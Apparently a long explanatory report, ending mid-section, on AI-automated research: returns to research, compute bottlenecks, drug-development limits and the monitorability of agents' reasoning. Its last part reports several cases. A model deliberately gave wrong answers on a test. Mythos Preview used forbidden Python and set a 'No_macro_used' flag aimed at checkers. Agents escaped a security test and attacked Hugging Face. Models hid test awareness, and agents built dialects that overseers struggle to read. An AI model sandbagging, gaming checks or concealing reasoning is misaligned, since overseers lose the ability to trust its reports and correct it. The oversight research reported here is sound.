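A twofold speed-up could be a one-off gain or the start of continued acceleration. To tell which, economists ask how much harder each improvement is to make than the last.

Let A be software efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Let R be research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which can be written as

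growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to extra effort at one moment. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. Growth stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, meaning efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. That ratio is r, the return to research.

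Now suppose AI does all the research, and that a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many equally able researchers. R then doubles whenever A does, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ exceeds β and growth speeds up as efficiency rises, with no extra chips or people. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows how long successive doublings would take if the first took 12 months and λ were 1.

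| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 174 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 0.5 |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates but doesn't explode immediately. The ten doublings take a little over six years at r = 1.2 and about three years and four months at r = 2, compared with ten years at r = 1.

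Cunningham and colleagues estimate r as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, by a 2024 estimate, and so did both staff and chips, which gives an r of 1, exactly on the line. The answer is very sensitive to the first number. Holding the growth of effort at threefold, the other estimates they cite imply the following:

| Estimate of yearly gain in efficiency | Gain | Implied r |
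|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and others, 2025, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and others, 2025, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and others, 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

The lower three estimates count only pretraining, while the upper two count the whole process of making a model, which explains part of the spread. In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Such estimates can't establish whether the true value is above or below 1.

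Those estimates come from years when staff and chips grew together, whereas in the feedback loop only the AI researchers multiply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a second test, of how much more research gets done when models improve. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch AI's index, so if r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by roughly 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff had reported a fourfold gain. That works out at 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that progress was not yet self-sustaining, although the return per point seems to be rising.

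To reach 15 per cent per point over those 16 points, staff would have had to become about ten times as productive. In October they reported being 12 times as productive. The models they were describing also scored higher on the index, which raises the required gain, but self-reports are now large enough that the result depends on whether they are accurate. METR's measurement doesn't settle that either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition and notes that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that a system can meet the condition before any acceleration is visible.

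### Thinking without experiments

The table of doublings is based on the assumption that more researchers means more research. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Giving labour and compute equal weight, and measuring both as multiples of today's level, it is

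output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of zero the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra labour is worthless without extra compute. At 1 the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute. Take Forethought's stipulation of 900 times the labour and leave compute as it is. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and

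output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 900 + ½) ≈ 2.0

The labour term has almost vanished, and what remains is the half of the formula that depends on chips.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times the labour | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 900 times the labour | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited labour | 2.0 | 32 | No limit |
| 900 times the labour and twice the compute | 4.0 | 18 | 42 |

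A small change in one parameter determines whether a country of geniuses would double the pace of AI research or multiply it by thirty. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit on the speedup when researchers have to wait, but here they can exceed the limit if thinking can substitute for experiments.

The two best-known estimates of the elasticity come from a 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They used data on how AI companies' staff and computing power changed as relative prices changed. In one estimate, labour and compute were good substitutes, but in the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were almost perfect complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

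### Five researchers' guesses

The employees Forethought reported on were in effect guessing at this elasticity. Their estimates, which ranged from 2 to 20 times faster, correspond to values between 0.5 and about 0.93. Most named how long experiments take to run as the main constraint. The speed-ups below follow from their answers about how long a given amount of progress would take with 900 times the labour.

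| Interviewee | One large project | Near-term progress | Longer-term progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 (3 years' worth) | 2 to 2.5 (10 years' worth), 3 (30 years' worth) |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 (5 years' worth) | Not given |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | Not given | 20 (60 years' worth) |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 (3 years' worth) | 2.5 to 3.3 (10 years' worth) |
| 5 | Not given | 3 (3 years' worth) | 5 to 10 (10 years' worth) |

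The fourth interviewee expected a burst followed by a slowdown, while the first and fifth thought the gains would grow over time. One interviewee said progress could slow because the easy improvements would run out unless compute grew to match. Another thought a new paradigm comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would probably appear within three to ten years, and that plentiful labour would bring it sooner.

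The interviewees differed most over how much researchers could get out of each experiment. One estimated that eliminating bugs would speed up experiments by 5 per cent, while two others estimated a speed-up of two to five times. Estimates for running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5 per cent to tenfold. Small experiments suit fast AI researchers because writing the code takes most of the time in them, but some methods only work at scale. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2 at all, so a researcher with only small models would have dropped it.

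The company could also work around a shortage of compute. Prompting, fine-tuning, and building software around a model all need little compute, and one interviewee thought fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by chips. Another expected the company to have its AI workers earn money to buy more chips.

The five interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought considers them more representative of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also predate reasoning models, which changed where the gains came from.

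### The case for fast, the case for slow

Forethought's researchers have made the fullest argument that software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that this could happen because r might well exceed 1. Davidson and Houlden estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that such a feedback loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

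They answer the compute objection partly by arguing that efficiency gains apply to experiments too. If A doubles, training a test model to a given level takes half the chips, so the same cluster can run more experiments. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the best current models, which keep growing. Davidson has countered that companies can run fewer near-frontier experiments as their largest runs grow, so if those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed years ago, and it hasn't.

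*AI 2027* stresses research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. A researcher with better taste learns more per experiment, so the same chips produce more progress. In the scenario, compute still limits Agent-3, but later agents overcome this limit because they are better than any human at deciding what to try. There is some evidence that models are acquiring this skill. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. But choosing the next step in a project someone else has defined is easier than choosing the project, and METR found models useless at designing new evaluations.

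One reason to expect slow progress is that past improvements in algorithms came while staff and chips were both roughly tripling each year, and nobody has observed what happens to algorithmic progress when one of them stops growing. Economists at Epoch AI and elsewhere suspect that the growth in chips caused much of the improvement. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill argued in 2025 that existing data cannot settle the debate and that experiments are needed.

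Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones, which is a specific reason for doubt. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² unless researchers get more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the pattern may also arise because companies that expect to have far more compute next year look for algorithms that will use it well. Researchers with fixed chips might look for different algorithms and find them.

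Uneven progress also limits the speedup. Suppose the cost of training has two equal parts and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part a thousand times cheaper would cut the total by just under half. Improvements to software that runs on chips have hard limits too, because code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result needs few resources, which would produce growth spurts that stall until AI can improve the part that has become the bottleneck. They also think that, in the near term, a narrow acceleration in coding, mathematics and other work that companies can test automatically is more likely than a broad one. METR's measurement covers exactly these well-specified tasks.

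Evidence since the summer has somewhat weakened the sceptics' case. In August 2025, METR asked experts and professional forecasters whether growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert put the probability at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. Anthropic's benchmark progress, a different measure, had nearly doubled in speed by October 2026. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. After investigating, it saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data within the next 12 months. It added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in, and that it was not confident in the latest one. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this view.

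How severe the bottleneck appears depends on how far to believe the staff's self-reports. If staff really had 12 times the labour, the production function gives progress 1.8 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.5 times as fast with an elasticity of 1. METR's figure of 1.7 for AI's contribution would then point to a severe bottleneck. If labour only tripled, an elasticity of 1 also gives 1.7, and there may be no bottleneck at all. The optimists' case is helped by the fact that part of the old growth came from larger training runs, which did not speed up. If that part was half, algorithmic research alone must have sped up about 2.4 times, which no amount of labour could produce with an elasticity of 0.5.

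### What speed, memory and sharing would change

The production function counts a researcher who is thirty times faster the same as thirty researchers, but the innovation model doesn't. If λ is 0.5, thirty times as many researchers speed up progress by only √30, or about 5.5 times, because they duplicate one another's work. Thinking faster doesn't add duplication. With enough compute for all of them, 900 times as many people at normal speed would make progress 30 times faster, while 30 times as many people at 30 times the speed would make it about 164 times faster (30 × √30). But speed by itself gives a single boost. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models higher baseline productivity as accelerating progress without changing whether progress amplifies itself. When experiments are the constraint, speed is the least useful of the three properties.

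Memory matters more in that case. An agent that remembers which experiments failed, and under what conditions, wastes fewer experiments, which is like having more compute. With 900 times the labour and an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the labour again raises output by less than a tenth of one per cent, while getting twice as much from each experiment roughly doubles it. The measured benefits of memory are much smaller so far, since in Qin and colleagues' half-hour tasks it mainly gave agents a better start.

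Sharing affects r by changing how much work the copies duplicate. If β is 0.5 and better coordination raises λ from 0.5 to 0.6, r rises from 1 to 1.2, which is enough to turn steady progress into accelerating progress. One of Forethought's interviewees expected large gains from fixing the communication failures of human companies. A shared plain-text list of what others have tried might produce most of the rise in λ. Sharing can also lower λ if it leads every copy to the same idea.

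If the pessimistic formula for training compute is right, it limits the gains from all three properties. Faster researchers with good memories and perfect communication would reach the point where A equals T sooner, and would then have to wait for more chips.

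## Which other sciences would speed up, and which would wait on experiments?

A population of fast AI researchers would help some fields far more than others. AI research is limited mainly by chips, and a company with enough money can buy more of them. Other sciences are limited by delays that are harder to shorten with money. Human cells divide about once a day, patients may need a year of treatment before anyone can tell whether it works, and a particle accelerator takes decades to plan and build.

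| What limits the field | Examples | What AI researchers could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought and calculation | Mathematics, theoretical physics, software | Nearly all the work | Choosing good problems, checking the results |
| Computer experiments | AI research, computational biology, climate modelling | Planning, coding, analysis | Computing time |
| Laboratory work | Cell biology, chemistry, materials | Design, analysis, some of the handling | Growth, reactions, shortages of equipment |
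| Processes with a fixed duration | Clinical trials, ageing, ecology, large instruments | Design, paperwork, analysis | Years of waiting |

Many fields belong in more than one row. Particle theorists, for example, can invent theories by thought alone, but they need accelerator data to choose between them.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

Mathematics produced the best-known results of 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a neighbouring field, theoretical physics, on 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists. The subjects range from fluid flow to black holes, and agents could neither guess the answers nor look them up. One problem is to calculate a property of a black hole in four dimensions that a published paper had worked out for five. One of that paper's co-authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation.

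The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, solved 49 of the 50 without help, at an average cost of $2.33. The one it missed required finding the equation that had produced a given curve. It wrote about 18,400 tokens per problem, which would take seven or eight minutes at the pace of the Navier–Stokes agents. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions. Without web search it solved 46, so the model seems to have memorised much of the physics literature.

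These were problems that apply known techniques to a new case. Agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October, and Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because a well-posed calculation comes late in research. Somebody first has to pick a question worth asking and, if it proves too hard, find an easier one that is still interesting. In their experience agents do this badly and dwell on details that people find dull, though they could not measure this. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that also tests derivations under altered theoretical conditions, is consistent with this view, since the remaining failures involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra.

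### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a general way to think about such limits. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output, which depends on what else is scarce. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains nothing from training more pilots. Amodei similarly asks how much, and how soon, greater intelligence helps with a task. He lists five things that can keep the benefit small: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to be strongest at first and to weaken as AI finds ways around some of them, for instance by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

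He thinks the returns in biology are high. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year. These discoveries are often tools, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone turned it into an editing tool. Most don't depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at once. He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

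Amodei doubts that the speedup could be a hundredfold, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. Suppose a century of biology contains a chain of ten discoveries, each needing the one before it and at least a year of experiments. No number of researchers could then make that century's progress in less than ten years. His tenfold estimate is therefore partly a guess about how long such chains are, and nobody has measured them. In a footnote, he concedes that AI might double the human lifespan within the decade without anyone being able to confirm it by then.

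Amodei's CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because biologists lacked data for part of those 25 years. They worked out what the repeats were for only in the mid-2000s, once databases held enough viral DNA for them to recognise pieces of it between the repeats. The record of drug development is a bigger problem for his view that medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold in sixty years, while biologists' knowledge and tools improved enormously. Some readers instead think Amodei is too cautious. One, in the LessWrong discussion *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, saw no argument in the essay for why AI should stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei thinks it probably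 won't, but that more intelligence will matter less and less as other limits take over.

### A century in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar speed for technology as a whole by a different method. It starts from the growth of research effort and allows for the two kinds of diminishing returns described in the previous section: ideas get harder to find (β), and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work (λ). With these included, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years, or nearly double every year. In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches the human total, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

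Forethought acknowledges that experiments, drug trials and equipment would slow this down. To allow for them, it raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, about ten times what its simple model needs. The conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

The argument depends heavily on that allowance, which Forethought assumes without deriving. A constant factor is the right correction if enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If it can't, progress has a ceiling. For example, if laboratories replace chips in the production function from the previous section, with an elasticity of 0.5, progress never exceeds twice its old pace, however many researchers there are. Reaching ten times the pace would then take at least five times the laboratories and equipment. Forethought replies that people would build them because the incentive would be enormous, and that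 AI researchers could spend millions of years of labour designing the most informative experiments. Both are plausible, but construction takes time, and the whole forecast covers only ten years.

Forethought also points out that the pace of progress is an average across fields. Suppose progress consists of four equally important parts. If one runs 37 times as fast as before and the other three don't speed up, the average is ten times as fast, and a decade brings a century of progress. The arithmetic is right, but if the fast quarter is mathematics and software, that century of progress would include hardly any new medicine.

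### One drug, from target to approval

A drug project begins with a target, usually a protein in the body that a drug could act on. Researchers look for a compound that affects the target, then test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials mainly test whether the drug is safe, Phase II trials test whether it helps patients, and Phase III trials test whether it does so in a large comparison. Regulators then review the results.

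Getting from a drug target to Phase I often takes three to six years, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. For drugs that succeed, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives averages of 2.3 years for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for review, or 10.5 in all. Adding 4.5 years, the midpoint of the first range, brings the whole path to 15 years. Other estimates are a little lower, such as the figure of just over 13 years in *Getting pharmaceutical* (2016).

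The AI-designed drug rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine is developing for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, went from target to Phase I in about 30 months, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. At that pace, the 15-year path to market would take 13 years. If discovery took no time, 10.5 years would remain, so by Amdahl's law faster discovery alone can't speed up that path by more than a factor of 1.43.

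Choosing better drugs matters more, because most candidates fail. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) found that between 2014 and 2023 candidates passed Phase I 47.3 per cent of the time, Phase II 28 per cent, Phase III 55 per cent and review 91.8 per cent. Together, these rates give a candidate entering Phase I a 6.7 per cent chance of approval, so a company needs about 15 candidates for each approved drug. The table adds up the years spent on all of them, assuming that failed trials take as long as successful ones. The success rates in the fourth row are roughly those of AI-discovered drugs so far, and those in the last row are invented.

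| Assumption | Candidates per approval | Years of development per approval, failures included | Years for the drug that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 15 | 135 | 15 |
| Discovery in 30 months | 15 | 105 | 13 |
| Discovery in no time | 15 | 68 | 10.5 |
| Discovery in 30 months; 85% pass Phase I and 40% Phase II | 5.8 | 54 | 13 |
| Discovery in 30 months; 85% pass Phase I, 80% Phase II and 80% Phase III | 2 | 22 | 13 |

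If discovery takes 30 months either way, better choices could cut the work behind each drug from 105 years to 22, but the successful drug would arrive no sooner. Companies develop many candidates at once, so the result would be more drugs. Patients would get a drug sooner where one attempt has to follow another. For example, a team that starts on its successful drug only after its first one fails in Phase II needs about 25 years at typical speeds. It would need 21 years if discovery took 30 months, and 13 if it also picked the right target the first time.

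Trials could also get shorter. Amodei blames much of their length on drugs that barely work, because a small benefit is hard to tell from chance. By a common rule of thumb, each arm of a trial needs 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the spread of outcomes among patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 per arm, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Drugs that get accelerated approval already finish clinical development about three years sooner, and regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. But infections occur quickly in a pandemic, and a slow disease takes as long to progress in 25 patients as in 400.

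### How AI-chosen drugs have done in trials

*Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 molecules discovered with AI had completed Phase I by the end of 2023, and 21 had succeeded. That is well above the usual rate, though with so few molecules the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 97 per cent. In Phase II, with an even smaller sample, about 40 per cent succeeded. Reviews call this normal, although it is higher than Chancellor's 28 per cent. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference between the phases to what each one tests. Success in Phase I depends mostly on whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI now seems good at designing molecules that do. Success in Phase II depends on whether acting on the target helps patients, and there is little sign yet that AI is better at predicting this.

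Even the Phase I result may be partly due to a cautious choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. A high pass rate also isn't always a good sign. Chancellor attributes part of the fall in the industry's Phase I pass rate, from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to below 40 per cent, to companies looking for early evidence of benefit and dropping weak drugs sooner, so a good AI researcher might stop more drugs in Phase I.

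Rentosertib has advanced furthest of the AI-assisted drugs. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, the volume of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on one of the doses and fell by 20 on the placebo. Insilico has since started a Phase III trial in China. Other AI-assisted drugs have done worse. One from Recursion showed limited benefit, and Exscientia stopped a programme after a competitor's data suggested that similar drugs had little effect.

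### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to decide what to try next. The idea predates language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the robot scientist Adam, which studied yeast genes and in 2009 became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. In 2020 a mobile robot searched for better photocatalysts (materials that use light to drive a reaction) by varying ten properties of the mixture at once. Coscientist, from 2023, uses a language model to design and run chemical reactions.

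Robots can reduce the number of rounds of experiments, though they don't make cells grow faster. Suppose one in a million combinations of ingredients works, and each round divides the remaining combinations into m groups and shows which group contains it. The search then takes log(1,000,000)/log(m) rounds. A person who tests ten groups at a time needs six rounds, or twelve weeks if each round takes two weeks. Robots that test a thousand at a time need two rounds, or four weeks. Testing a hundred times as many groups per round makes the search only three times faster, and real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so neatly.

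Robots can also produce results faster than people can interpret them. A-Lab, another system from 2023, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. In tests of the chemistry agent ChemCrow, GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when judging its own work. Current models probably judge better, but chemists still need measurements to check a result. At Purdue, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents wrote up results in five areas of theory, but in a sixth area, which needed a laboratory, they could only propose experiments.

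### Where an agent's own memory might matter more

Laboratory scientists know many things they never write down, such as how a failing culture looks a day before it fails, or which instrument drifts in the afternoon. Ding and colleagues report that some critics think today's agents are unsuited to autonomous discovery partly because they lack this tacit knowledge. An agent that had run the same equipment for a year might acquire some of it. Its memories would also be worth more than those of an agent doing computing tasks, because relearning a lesson could take weeks of cell culture instead of minutes. Two agents in different laboratories would have different experience without anyone having to arrange it.

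All of this is conjecture. The most direct test of agents' memory, by Qin and colleagues, used half-hour computer tasks, so a fresh agent could soon catch up. A drug project lasts more than a decade, while AI companies replace their best models several times a year. A new model can't use an old one's saved KV cache or trained add-ons because its weights are different. Only what successive agents write down could last the whole project, and tacit knowledge is by definition the hardest part to write down.

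## Could people still read and check the work?

The agents in the large runs of 2026 reasoned and exchanged messages in text, so the companies running them could in principle read all of it. They could no longer do so if agents shared internal numbers directly. Checking results is a separate problem, because an engineer can test a bridge without knowing what its designer was thinking, and a reader can follow every line of a wrong proof without noticing the mistake.

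### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working through a problem too long to solve in a single step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes this text as a useful but incomplete record of the model's reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI caught a model misbehaving in training by monitoring its chain of thought. Many people think closer monitoring would also have let the company stop its agents sooner in July 2026, when they got out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

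A model's chain of thought can show knowledge that its answers don't. In one test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, a model listed all ten correct answers in its chain of thought, then submitted only five and deliberately got two of them wrong. Anyone reading only the answers would have underestimated what it knew.

But a model only has to write down what it cannot work out in a single pass, and it may leave out things that matter. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, probes of the model's internal numbers found signs in 29 per cent of transcripts that it recognised it was being tested, but it wrote this down in about 1 per cent. When GPT-6 Astra immediately answers a question that takes people 15 minutes, it leaves no reasoning to read.

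### Recurrent depth

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, probably around 100 in the largest models. Through the KV cache, each layer can also use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens. Layer 40 can use results from the 39 layers below it, but not from layer 60. A chain of unwritten steps therefore can't be longer than the stack, however long the text is. To continue the chain, the model has to write a token and start again at the bottom layer. Neuralese of the kind described in *AI 2027* removes this limit by feeding the top layer's numbers back into the bottom layer in place of a written token.

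In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported, from an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built Astra with a technique called recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose writer worked on *AI 2027*, explains it with a model of four layers. Normally the numbers go through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the looped version they return from layer 3 to layer 2 and go through that pair three times before moving on:

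1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model has only four layers of weights but does eight layers of processing for each token. Over ten steps of thought, the designs compare like this:

| Four-layer model | Longest chain of processing with nothing written |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, one token per step | 4 layers |
| Layers 2 and 3 looped three times, one token per step | 8 layers |
| Top layer's numbers fed back in place of tokens | 40 layers |

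Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". By his argument, Astra belongs in the second row, and looping is no worse than adding layers, which companies have always done. Nobody objected when GPT-2's 48 layers became GPT-3's 96. For illustration, Astral Codex Ten supposes that GPT-4 had 120 layers, that Astra has the equivalent of 180, and that a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. GPT-4 would then have to write part of the plan down at least eight times, and Astra at least five.

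This did not satisfy the critics. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had said that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some critics object to the precedent more than to the number of layers. They want a norm that no company gives up any monitorability for performance, which is hard to restore once a leading company has made a small exception. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's newsletter, Transformer, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

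Pachocki's comparison is fair but incomplete, because depth is a poor measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. The questions that Astra can probably answer without written reasoning take people five to thirteen times as long as those GPT-5.5 could answer that way. Either this ability grows much more than proportionally with depth, or something else improved as well. In both cases, a twofold difference in depth can come with a much larger difference in how much reasoning people cannot read.

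Two obstacles discourage OpenAI from looping without limit, though neither looks permanent. Every extra loop uses computing power that could have gone into generating more tokens, so some balance between the two works best. Models also learn step-by-step reasoning largely from human writing, which contains no examples of looped thought.

### Text that people cannot follow

Reasoning and messages can also become hard to read even if they are still text. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compares human writing with text from nine recent models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. It counts constructions that psychologists know slow readers down, such as stacked nouns, rare word combinations and long gaps between words that belong together. All nine models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and wrote more sentences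 in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do.

They then translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but replaces the wording. Most of the difficult constructions became less common, so the models could have expressed the same content more simply. Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards correct answers that use few tokens and gives little weight to clarity. When they trained a model with a penalty for length, it learned to choose the shorter of two phrasings, even for choices the training had not covered.

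They measured sentence structure but did not test whether people understood less. The trend is also not uniform, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on 19 of 21 measures of difficulty. But if the explanation is correct, it applies more strongly to agents that write mainly for each other, because no human reader is there to complain.

*GlossoGen* (2026) tested that situation by giving groups of agents a shared task and a time budget of either 2,000 or 150 seconds. With 150 seconds, the agents failed most of the time. The groups that succeeded had invented a language that went well beyond abbreviations. According to the paper, most people would struggle to decode it without much time and context.

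The larger study, by the New York AI laboratory Emergence, put ten agents in each of eight simulated worlds, mostly for 16 days. Seven worlds each ran on one company's model, and the eighth used a mix. The agents managed resources, built tools and voted on common rules. Nobody asked them to invent a language, but individual agents coined expressions and others picked them up. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, a Russian news report, Emergence's graders found 40 per cent of messages hard to follow in the world that ran on Google's Gemini, 35 per cent in OpenAI's and 30 per cent in Claude's.

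Those graders were other language models, instructed to judge whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning. A model might understand jargon better than a person would, or misjudge what people find difficult, so the true figure for human readers could be higher or lower. Press accounts left out this detail. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that up to half the messages became unintelligible to humans. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) gives higher shares for the first days, about 55 per cent for Gemini, and credits human reviewers. The Insider worked from the laboratory's full report, so its description of the method is safer to rely on. Emergence had not released the transcripts by late September, so outsiders could not repeat the grading.

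Much of the jargon makes sense once someone explains it. A Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". Cold hands were independent reviewers, and the paper had presumably become more accurate after each review. Emergence adds that shared jargon alone is not evidence that agents are hiding anything.

Human laboratories have jargon too, and a new student learns it within months. A supervisor of AI researchers would struggle with the number of dialects and how fast they change. Agents in these worlds developed dialects in about two weeks. A company with a thousand separate groups of agents, each with its own history, might have a thousand vocabularies, all changing faster than anyone could learn them. The company could use another model to translate, but the supervisor would then have to trust the translation.

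### Turning internal numbers back into words

People may also be able to translate reasoning that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which The Decoder describes, have two parts. One turns the list of numbers at a single layer of a model into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Anthropic trains both parts together and rewards them when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so a description that left out most of what the numbers encode would earn less reward.

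That reward doesn't require the second part to interpret the words as a person would, so Anthropic has to test the descriptions' accuracy separately. The descriptions get the general topic right about 64 per cent of the time, but specific quotations or numbers only 24 per cent. They often include invented details. The method also takes a lot of computation and reads one layer at a time.

It has still found things that the chain of thought did not contain. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In another test, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros or Python scripts. It used Python anyway and added a variable named No_macro_used,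 set to true. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the descriptions mentioned a marker meant for possible checkers.

With such error rates, a description can suggest what to investigate, but researchers still need to check it. Anthropic used descriptions this way when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples, which they later found. In a benchmark, agents with these descriptions identified the cause of a model's misbehaviour in 12 per cent of runs, while agents with most other tools almost never did.

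Reading a whole population's neuralese this way would take much more work. Suppose one agent sent another the hidden states for 200 tokens from all 80 layers of a model, which is 16,000 lists of numbers. If each list took 50 words to describe, a supervisor would have to read 800,000 words about a message that could have been 150 words of English. Each agent that had changed its own weights might also need a translator trained for it.

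### More text than anyone can read

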